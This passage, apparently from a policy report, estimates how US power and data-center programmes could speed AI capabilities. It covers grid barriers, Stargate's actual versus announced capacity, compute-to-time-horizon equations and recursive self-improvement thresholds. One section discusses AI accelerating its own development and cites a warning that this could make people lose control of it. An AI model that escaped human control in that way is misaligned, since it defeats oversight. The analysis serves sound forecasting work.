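In *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), RAND researchers tried to rank the obstacles to power supply, narrowing 66 barriers to the 17 that the federal government could meaningfully help remove by 2030. They estimate that better rules for connecting power plants to the grid could unlock 65 to 130 GW, faster permits 16 to 54 GW, backup and on-site generators 11 to 106 GW, and better use of existing transmission lines up to about 7 GW, possibly more. This power would serve every user of the grid. The ranges are wide, but the lowest estimate for connections exceeds the highest for permits, the main subject of Executive Order 14318.

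### What federal land can supply

RAND's siting study examines the most visible federal offer for addressing the power shortage. Its 31 candidate locations include 12 military sites and 17 Energy Department sites. The researchers estimated the present-value cost (total future costs discounted to today's money) of powering a 1 GW data center at each location with four combinations of power generation. They then varied the data center's size, cost of capital and cooling needs to see whether the ranking held.

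No location was best under all conditions, though sites in the Southwest did best in most scenarios and several in the Northeast stayed at the bottom. But the shortage of generation was consistent across both departments, so a developer who leases a site still has to obtain turbines, fuel and transmission, which have long queues.

The study also describes a RAND exercise with 14 participants from government and industry, in which opposition, lawsuits and infrastructure disputes at a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises. The exercise shows a possible course of events but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

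RAND's earlier *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) helps check how much companies gain from federal land. It scores 22 places on energy supply, the surrounding grid, supporting inputs such as water and labour, the environment, and local politics. Most had moderate potential. It ranks Stargate's Abilene campus among the highest, alongside two government sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus. So a private developer had found a location as good as the best federal ones without being offered federal land.

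On this evidence, electricity is the scarcest input for American campuses of a gigawatt or more, and chips are probably nearly as scarce. So federal help with grid connections or generation should bring forward more capacity than offering land alone, but only until chips run short.

### Why bigger projects take longer

The scarcest input also changes with the size of the investment. Epoch AI built an argument on this when OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute. It reasons that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are uncertain and an overestimate would be ruinous. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to fund one step of perhaps tenfold instead, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each larger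 step takes longer to build, so the time between decisions grows and compute grows more slowly.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the wait at each level of spending. A fab is a factory that makes chips.

| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
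| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Most rows are based on one or two known cases. Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips a few days ahead. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Upgrading a fab requires new machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive and then have to be installed. For a new fab, Epoch AI starts with the three years that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take, then adds time for permits and preparation.

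Epoch AI concludes from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. The table is roughly consistent with this. Between buying chips and building a fab, the lead time rises by about four years and the investment rises about 1,700-fold, using the middle of the first range. That is a little over three tenfold increases, at about 1.2 years each.

OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI moves the date to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so an extra year for each would explain less than half of the delay. The rest accumulates because investors who wait longer for the result of one expansion start the next one later.

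The argument covers a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep multiplying the compute in their training runs by five each year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock. It also acknowledged that better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it is deployed, which would remove the wait, and that AI and robots might speed up construction. The lengthening might also be half as large as Epoch AI thought, but the essay is inconsistent here, because it compares four months with eight when its headline estimate is a year.

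Epoch AI also concedes that determined builders can shorten lead times. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes two years. Enough political will and upfront spending, "such as through an 'AI Manhattan Project'", could shorten schedules further, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. The potential to shorten schedules is the strongest case that a government programme matters. A successful programme would shorten the waits for data centers and power plants, but most current US measures would do much less about the wait for fabs, which become the limit at the largest scale.

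Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. That growth is faster than the 2.2-fold trend that Epoch AI expected to weaken. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it tells us little about the 2030s, when companies would need new fabs.

### How fast builders have worked

Epoch AI has since measured how long large American campuses take to build, using satellite images, permits and company statements to date when land clearing begins, when the first building runs, and when total power reaches 1 GW. Where it has no direct evidence that a building is running, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data center, or longer if power or cooling equipment is missing.

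GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the tracked projects took between just over a year and 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI's Colossus 2 had the fastest projected schedule, at 12 months.

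Abilene fits the pattern. Its first building was running 16 months after land clearing began. The campus should pass 1 GW of total power only when its last two buildings open, which Epoch AI estimates will happen in November 2026, 29 months after clearing began. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will cost $31.2 billion, and the lead-time table gives two to three years for a project of about that size. The middle of the table has therefore held up well, except for xAI, which was already noted as an exception in the table's source.

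These measurements make the industry look faster than it is. The median includes only sites that have reached a gigawatt, so it omits the slowest projects until they do. The measurements also start at land clearing, after the developer has found the land and obtained many of the permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the whole process, from buying land to delivering a data center, at more than four years in some cases. Permit reform mainly affects the time before land clearing, so an assessor who uses the shorter figures may overlook the months that a programme saves.

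### Stargate's promises and its running capacity

Stargate was announced with a goal for 2029, so it is a useful test of how far announcements run ahead of construction. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026), OpenAI said it had already exceeded the 10 GW of American capacity it had committed to "securing" by 2029, and that it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

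Data centers with 3 GW of capacity can't be built in 90 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* explains that OpenAI's additions were contracts, 2 GW of them with Amazon. A week before OpenAI's statement, Oracle had indicated that only 200 MW was running at Abilene, the one Stargate site in operation. With cooling and other systems, that comes to about 300 MW, or 3 percent of the 10 GW goal. OpenAI's total compute was much larger, because it was already renting 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, mostly from cloud companies.

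Outside trackers can also count capacity before it is built. On 17 April Epoch AI published an estimate of 0.6 GW at Abilene. Five days later, after Oracle's post, Epoch AI recorded in its *Changelog* that it had cut the figure to cover only the first two buildings and moved the date for the last two from July to November.

Delivery then sped up, and by September Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW of computing power. The other sites are at much earlier stages. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the later forecast for New Mexico from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

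| Stargate site | Planned total power | Construction began | Expected full operation | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | mid-2024 | November 2026 | on-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | August 2025 | November 2028 | on-site gas |
| Santa Teresa, New Mexico | 2.45 GW | October 2025 | end of 2028, or after 2029's first power | on-site fuel cells |
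| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | September 2025 | end of 2028 | mostly new on-site supply |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | early 2026 | end of 2028 | grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | late 2025 | end of 2028 | grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | late 2025 | unknown | grid |

A data-center building can be finished months before its compute is usable. At Shackelford, the developer, Vantage, promised the first building for late 2026. A Texas filing puts the end of construction in February 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. The building should therefore start running in August 2027, at least eight months after the date Vantage advertised.

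OpenAI has also paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. An American programme that attracted the chips meant for those sites would raise American capacity without changing the world's total compute. That shift would matter to someone worried about a rival state but hardly at all to someone worried about misalignment.

Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own on-site generation, by Cleanview's count, which was meant to speed up the project. Abilene's first two buildings took 12 months to build, the fastest Cleanview has measured. Power and cooling equipment failed in the first winter, and the site went offline for days at a time. The third and fourth buildings missed their March 2026 date. Crusoe had not brought them online when Cleanview checked in June, although Epoch AI estimates that they started in late May.

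Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as work began at Abilene, and connected it to the grid. The campus passed 1 GW in March 2026, about eight months before Abilene is expected to.

Cleanview takes this as evidence that grid power beat on-site power. The comparison suggests as much, but it involves only two sites, which had different builders, and part of the explanation doesn't fit Abilene well. Satellite images showed Abilene's on-site plant complete in March 2026, when the third and fourth buildings were still not fully running, so something other than generation was probably holding them up. The extra cost of building a private power plant is better established than the delay.

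The wider industry may be keeping to schedule better than Stargate. Press reports in April 2026 claimed that half of the American capacity planned for that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues respond that these counts include speculative projects with no financing or equipment orders. Over six months, their own forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that developers lease out. They sell this forecast, so they have a reason to defend it, but their example from Texas is persuasive. Customers there had asked to connect more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand, and the analysts classify 311 GW of the data-center requests as phantom. A programme that rescued such projects would report large totals, but most of the projects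 would never have held chips.

Still, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, on Nvidia GB200 systems at Stargate's Abilene site. The site then had two operating buildings with about 255,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. So a small part of Stargate's promised capacity was enough to train a flagship model. Without Abilene, OpenAI might have trained GPT-5.5 later, or it might have used other chips and delayed some experiments, depending on how it divides its compute.

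### Who gets the new chips

Most AI chips probably serve users other than the leading frontier developers, so an assessor has to ask who will use a new campus. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. Google and Meta owned another third, but their frontier labs probably used only about half of it.

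The shares depend on how many chips were running, which nobody has counted. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The leading developers are likely to take a larger share of new sites than they hold of existing compute, because they are growing faster than everyone else. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute each year while the world's total triples. They would take 30 percent of the new compute in the first year and 40 percent in the second, and would hold about 80 percent of all compute within five years.

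While other users hold most of the chips, a leading developer can expand by outbidding them, so it would probably have found much of its compute without government help. Once it holds most of the chips, it can grow only as fast as the world produces and powers new ones. A programme that speeds up construction should therefore matter more to frontier developers later in the decade, provided that chip production keeps up.

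For an individual site, the assessor can often identify the actual user instead of relying on these averages. Portsmouth's compute will go to OpenAI, but Paducah still had no tenant in August 2026 and could end up running recommender systems. Even a named user can change. xAI built Colossus 1 for itself and then rented all of it to Anthropic.

### A running example

The first of the five estimates can now be made for an invented case. A frontier developer has 10 GW of capacity. A government programme helps it open a 2 GW campus 12 months earlier than it otherwise would have. Half of the chips in that campus would have run for the same developer at other sites during those months, and the other half would have waited for a building with power. The programme adds:

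2 GW × ½ = 1 GW, for 12 months

1 GW ÷ 10 GW = 10 percent more capacity, for one year

Each number in the sum can fail.

A developer with 10 GW will keep growing during the year. OpenAI expected to reach capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI interprets as growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that starts the year with 10 GW ends it with 25 GW, and the extra gigawatt falls from 10 percent of its capacity to 4 percent, averaging about 6.5 percent over the year.

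The programme may not have saved the full 12 months. If it relieved something other than the scarcest input, it saved no time. It may also have saved four months on a connection and then run into a shortage of turbines. The date the computing would have come online without the programme is always a guess, and the developer, who knows most about it, has a reason to credit the government when it wants more help. Dated permits and equipment orders from before the programme are the best check.

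The extra 2 GW would arrive gradually, because campuses open one building at a time. Abilene took about 13 months to go from its first running building to its last. If the programme moves that whole sequence forward by a year, the extra capacity rises and then falls over about two years, peaking slightly below 2 GW before the deduction for displaced chips. The total in gigawatt-years is the same as in the simple sum, where the 2 GW arrives all at once.

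The share of chips that would have run elsewhere without the programme, assumed here to be half, is the least certain number and the one that matters most. If chips are the scarcest input, all of them would have run elsewhere for the developer, and the programme adds nothing. If power is the scarcest and the chips would have sat in boxes, the programme adds the full 2 GW, or 20 percent. If half the chips would instead have gone to a cloud company's other customers, the developer still gains 2 GW, but the world gains only 1 GW. Public evidence on chip deliveries and waiting times rarely shows which of these cases applies.

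A campus that opens early gets older chips. Compute per watt at record sites has doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, a 2 GW campus equipped a year early holds about 30 percent less compute than one equipped on the later date. From month 13, the developer would be slightly worse off than without the programme until it replaced the chips.

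## Converting extra computing into earlier capabilities

In the running example, a government programme gives a frontier developer 10 percent more compute for a year. The second estimate is how many months sooner that developer's models could do a specified dangerous task. Researchers can't plot progress towards a capability that no AI system has yet, so they use a substitute called the time horizon. METR, which tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

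An AI system's time horizon on software tasks is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for its ability to run a serious cyberattack unaided, because a system that can't finish a day's work is unlikely to manage an operation that takes weeks.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest AI time horizons doubled about every seven months, and AI developers' compute also grew at a steady rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how the growth in time horizons might depend on the growth in compute.

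### From compute to time horizon

Their first equation makes the horizon, Y, depend on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms double A, the developer can train an equally good AI system with half the compute. F can be any smooth function. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1 percent. Then:

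growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments. For this step Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation and make experimental compute, E, its only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If a developer starts adding experimental compute faster, A grows faster too, but a larger A then makes further gains harder. Growth settles at the rate where the top and bottom of that fraction rise together:

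growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues expect most of this adjustment to take months, because compute is growing so quickly. They then assume that training and experimental compute both grow in step with a developer's total research compute, which gives the result:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If everything before the last term is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates for six years.

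γ is estimated at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives only 2.8 times the horizon if the algorithms stay the same. An earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, which means experiments contribute almost as much as bigger training runs. Together, these estimates imply that doubling research compute multiplies the horizon by about 1.85.

The equations leave out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They note that a company short of money would probably slow its hiring as well, which would bring the figure back towards 50.

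### The test on Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of AI models that come in several sizes. Each developer used nearly the same training methods for every model in its family, so within a family A stays roughly fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

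Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each pairing of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same accuracy on its training text, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

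A straight line therefore fits fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because the fit covers only two families and some flattening remains. The slope also implies that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate of threefold, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

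A larger limitation is that the test covers only the first equation, with the algorithms held fixed, and not whether better algorithms require more experimental compute. Critics dispute that second link, and adding more Llama and Qwen models could not test it.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the result to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer at 80 percent because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow years. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late rather than the two years the straight line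 gives.

Horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind these forecasts, so the forecast dates are probably too late. But if the equations hold, the forecasts still show how much a lasting slowdown in compute can matter.

### What a single programme buys

A programme that opens one campus early does something much smaller. It adds a share d to a developer's compute while that compute keeps growing g-fold a year. Without the programme, the developer would have reached the same level after a wait of t years, where g^t = 1 + d. In months, that wait is:

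months gained = 12 × ln(1 + d) ÷ ln(g)

The constants γ, λ and β cancel because they determine both how much the extra compute extends the horizon and how fast the horizon was already growing.

For the running example, d is 0.10. If the developer's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the trend that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, the programme saves the developer about 1.45 months. At fourfold growth, it saves about 0.8 months. A developer that is already expanding quickly saves less time because it would soon have had the compute anyway.

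The table applies the formula to the other versions of the running example. The figures are illustrative, and each is the maximum possible under the equations.

| Extra compute | Growth of 2.2× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent (the extra gigawatt once the developer has 25 GW) | 0.6 months | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 6.5 percent (the average over the year) | 1.0 months | 0.8 months | 0.5 months |
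| 10 percent (the simple sum) | 1.45 months | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |
| 20 percent (if all the chips would otherwise have sat idle) | 2.8 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |

The best single estimate for the running example is probably 0.8 months, in the middle column, because it accounts for the developer's own growth during the year.

The true gain could easily be smaller, because the formula assumes that the developer splits the new campus's computing between training and experiments in its usual proportions. If the developer uses the whole campus to serve customers, the direct gain is zero, although the revenue might pay for research later.

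The gain also takes time to build up and then fades. Extra training compute helps as soon as a training run uses it, but better algorithms accumulate gradually. If half of the adjustment in algorithms takes six months, the developer would have gained about 1.3 of a possible 1.45 months by the end of the programme's year. The campus would have opened by then even without the programme, so the advantage in training compute disappears. The better algorithms are still worth about half a month, but that lead halves every six months. A dangerous capability due during the year could arrive several weeks early, while one due two years after that year ends would arrive about a day early.

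### What faster growth buys

A government can also change how fast compute grows year after year. A lasting reform of grid connections could do this, but a single campus can't.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The industry as a whole is growing more slowly, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter increasing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers can't outpace the industry indefinitely by taking a larger share of its chips, and Epoch AI doubts that the whole buildout could speed up enough to sustain their growth, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

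Suppose a developer's compute doubles every 6 months, or grows fourfold a year, and its horizon doubles every 4 months. If its compute growth then falls to the industry's 2.5-fold a year, horizon growth falls under the proportional rule to ln(2.5) ÷ ln(4), or 66 percent, of its old rate, and the doubling time rises from 4 months to about 6. Five doublings, from one day's work to 32 days' work, would take about 30 months instead of 20.

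This is also an illustration. Policies that kept the developer at fourfold growth would bring the milestone forward by ten months, compared with one month or less for the early campus. A developer growing 2.5-fold a year would need to more than double its compute overnight to gain ten months from a single addition.

*Slowdown After 2028* describes a harsher case, in which spending on training systems stops rising. The compute of the largest systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies have spent more on each one. The essay estimates that a system on the same trend would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which investors probably won't pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without rising spending, compute would grow only as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4-fold a year, and the proportional rule would stretch a four-month doubling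 to about 15 months. Money would then be the scarcest input, so public finance could bring capabilities forward more than quicker permits could.

Any such change would take time to have an effect. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes months, but a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that a freeze on all new compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress, because companies would learn to make better use of the staff and chips they had. If the commenter is right, a policy that changes construction in 2027 would have its full effect on algorithmic progress around 2030.

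### Horizons have recently outrun compute

The proportional rule implies that horizon growth speeds up only when compute growth does, which doesn't fit the recent record well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months in June. Even a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old seven-month pace. Both estimates of the doubling time are uncertain because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but few estimates from 2026 are as slow as seven months.

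Compute growth has risen much less than horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate as its horizons up to 2025, or around 3.3-fold a year. Its compute spending now grows threefold a year, and each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, so its compute grows about 4.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute growth has risen by about 20 percent and horizon growth by 75 percent. Extra compute therefore accounts for little more than a quarter of the speed-up in horizon growth.

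Computing capacity added in earlier years might account for some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chips arrived. If researchers need two years to make full use of new chips, part of the effect of that growth would have appeared in the AI systems of 2025.

Changes in training methods are a better-documented explanation, and GPT-5 is the clearest case. Released by OpenAI in August 2025, it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although its training run was probably smaller. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a system that has already learned from a huge body of text. Developers had typically used 100 times more compute for the first stage, called pre-training, than for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to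 train AI systems to reason through problems step by step, which made extra post-training far more valuable.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, a model built with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one built with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods.

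OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a system as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments, more specialised data and more time, and Anthropic's systems were already beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI chose a smaller system and released it sooner.

In the Whitfill equations, C fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and A rose more than enough to compensate. OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled over the same period, so the gains in A took more chips. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence that a better AI system doesn't need a bigger training run, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need more compute in total.

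But even the total looks too small to explain how fast the horizon grew. Spending grew 1.8-fold and computing got cheaper, so research compute grew about 2.5-fold. At the old ratio of compute growth to horizon growth, the horizon would have doubled about every nine months, but it doubled at least twice as fast.

The gains from post-training may not last. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which was possible only while it was a tiny share of total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that pace to last not much more than a year. It also expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 on more compute than it used for GPT-4.5.

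An assessor can allow for all this by asking what share of horizon growth comes from compute. If the share is half, every gain in the table above halves, and the running example's 1.45 months becomes 0.7. The slowdown from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would then add four months to the time five doublings take, for a total of 24 months, instead of the ten months it adds under the proportional rule.

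### Software-driven acceleration

AI systems may be starting to do the research that improves AI systems, in which case algorithms could keep improving without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their equations assume this is not happening and would hold only until it began.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that AI could speed up its own development. An AI system that can do research would improve the algorithms, better algorithms would yield a better system from the same chips, and that system would do the next round of research faster. Eth and Davidson called the extreme form a software intelligence explosion in a 2025 report. Whether this loop is real matters particularly to critics of a buildout, because Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk that people lose control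 of it.

AI developers' behaviour offers some evidence that extra computing can speed up AI development. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Anthropic compared its AI systems' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its own researchers. Its 2025 systems made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

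The usual reply is that testing ideas takes chips. An AI system can propose a thousand changes to a training method overnight, but finding out which ones work requires training models. OpenAI spends far more on experiments than on final training runs, which it probably wouldn't do if it could judge ideas without testing them.

Because that evidence comes from researchers with plentiful chips, it can't show how well they would manage if the supply stopped growing and they had reason to invent tests that need less computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute in AI research from changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

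A second form of the reply is that much algorithmic progress may work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability only until algorithmic efficiency matches training compute, after which more research has no effect without more compute.

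Cunningham and colleagues also give the counterargument that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because those were the runs they had to improve. If compute stopped growing, developers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, who include economists from several universities and METR staff, treat this dispute as a quantitative question. They define self-sustaining acceleration as the state in which AI systems can speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. This requires more than automated research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that each improvement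 might be harder to find than the last, so progress could slow even if machines did all the research.

Whether it slows down or speeds up depends on three quantities multiplied together:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The product of the three quantities therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

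Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies could not show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Mythos Preview said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and meeting the threshold would have taken about a tenfold gain.

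Even the 9 percent is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers produces a smaller gain in results. METR has also tested AI agents on a standard exercise, which is to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas extra spending on people kept producing gains.

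The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. One figure that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress across the whole training process at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so the 9 percent would be enough. But if AI agents have already raised the growth of research effort to ninefold a year, while algorithms still improve threefold, the return is one half and the threshold rises to about 31 percent. AI companies hold the data that would settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues have published a list of what the companies could safely release.

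In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two economists describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of them, Parker Whitfill, also worked out the equations that assume no bottleneck. A fair reading is that the self-improvement loop is real and getting stronger, but probably falls short of sustaining itself.

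Larger forecasting models don't narrow the range much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the same team's previous model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the number of parameters from 33 to 8. It criticizes the larger model because one assumption, about how quickly growth in horizons speeds up, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

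An assessor needs to know how much a programme changes the forecast date, and that difference is often steadier than the date itself. A one-month gain can therefore be meaningful even when the forecast range spans 21 years. The assessor can run the same forecast with and without the extra compute and compare the two dates. An error in an assumption about horizons affects both dates, so much of it cancels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that forecasters ask how a projected date changes under different policies, because a date alone gives a government little help in choosing between them. It also recommends that independent researchers test the influential models, which few have done.

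### What a buildout does if the loop takes off

As long as the loop is too weak to sustain itself, it has little effect on how many months of progress extra computing gains. A productivity gain of 9 percent per point, multiplied by 6.5, gives a loop strength of about 0.59. Each improvement then leads to another 0.59 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original. New chips therefore add about 2.4 times as much capability as they would without the loop. But the loop also multiplies the progress the developer was already making, so the months gained stay near the figures in the table, though the full gain takes longer to arrive.

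The loop may also explain part of the gap between horizons and compute. If it strengthened between 2024 and 2026, horizons would have grown faster without a matching change in chips, as the record seems to show.

If the strength passes 1, the conversion fails, because capability can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. A programme could still affect when that point arrives. Suppose the running example's campus brings it forward by a month. Everything that follows then also comes about a month early, even though the campus added computing only temporarily. In the compute-bound world, the one-month lead would fade once the campus would have opened anyway.

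Slowing construction also has a different effect after the threshold. Before it, slower growth in compute delays dangerous capabilities, by ten months in the illustration above. After it, halting new data centers would not stop the loop, because the existing chips would keep running it. Having more chips at that point would probably make the acceleration faster, since they could run more AI researchers or more experiments, and this would affect how long the last stretch of development lasts.

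An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check an answer quickly than across the whole economy. Cyberattacks may be another such field, since an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked. The capability in the running example could therefore arrive early even if AI remained mediocre at most other jobs, and an assessor who tracked only economic output would notice it late.

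For now, the compute-bound conversion is the better starting point, because the best estimate of the loop falls below the threshold. It puts the running example's gain at about 0.8 months, or half that if compute drives only half of the progress. A separate calculation should cover the chance that the loop takes off while the programme is running. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute, meaning chips and algorithms together, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8 percent. They answered before most of the 2026 evidence on coding agents appeared, so those figures may now be too low.

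## Estimating how rival countries respond

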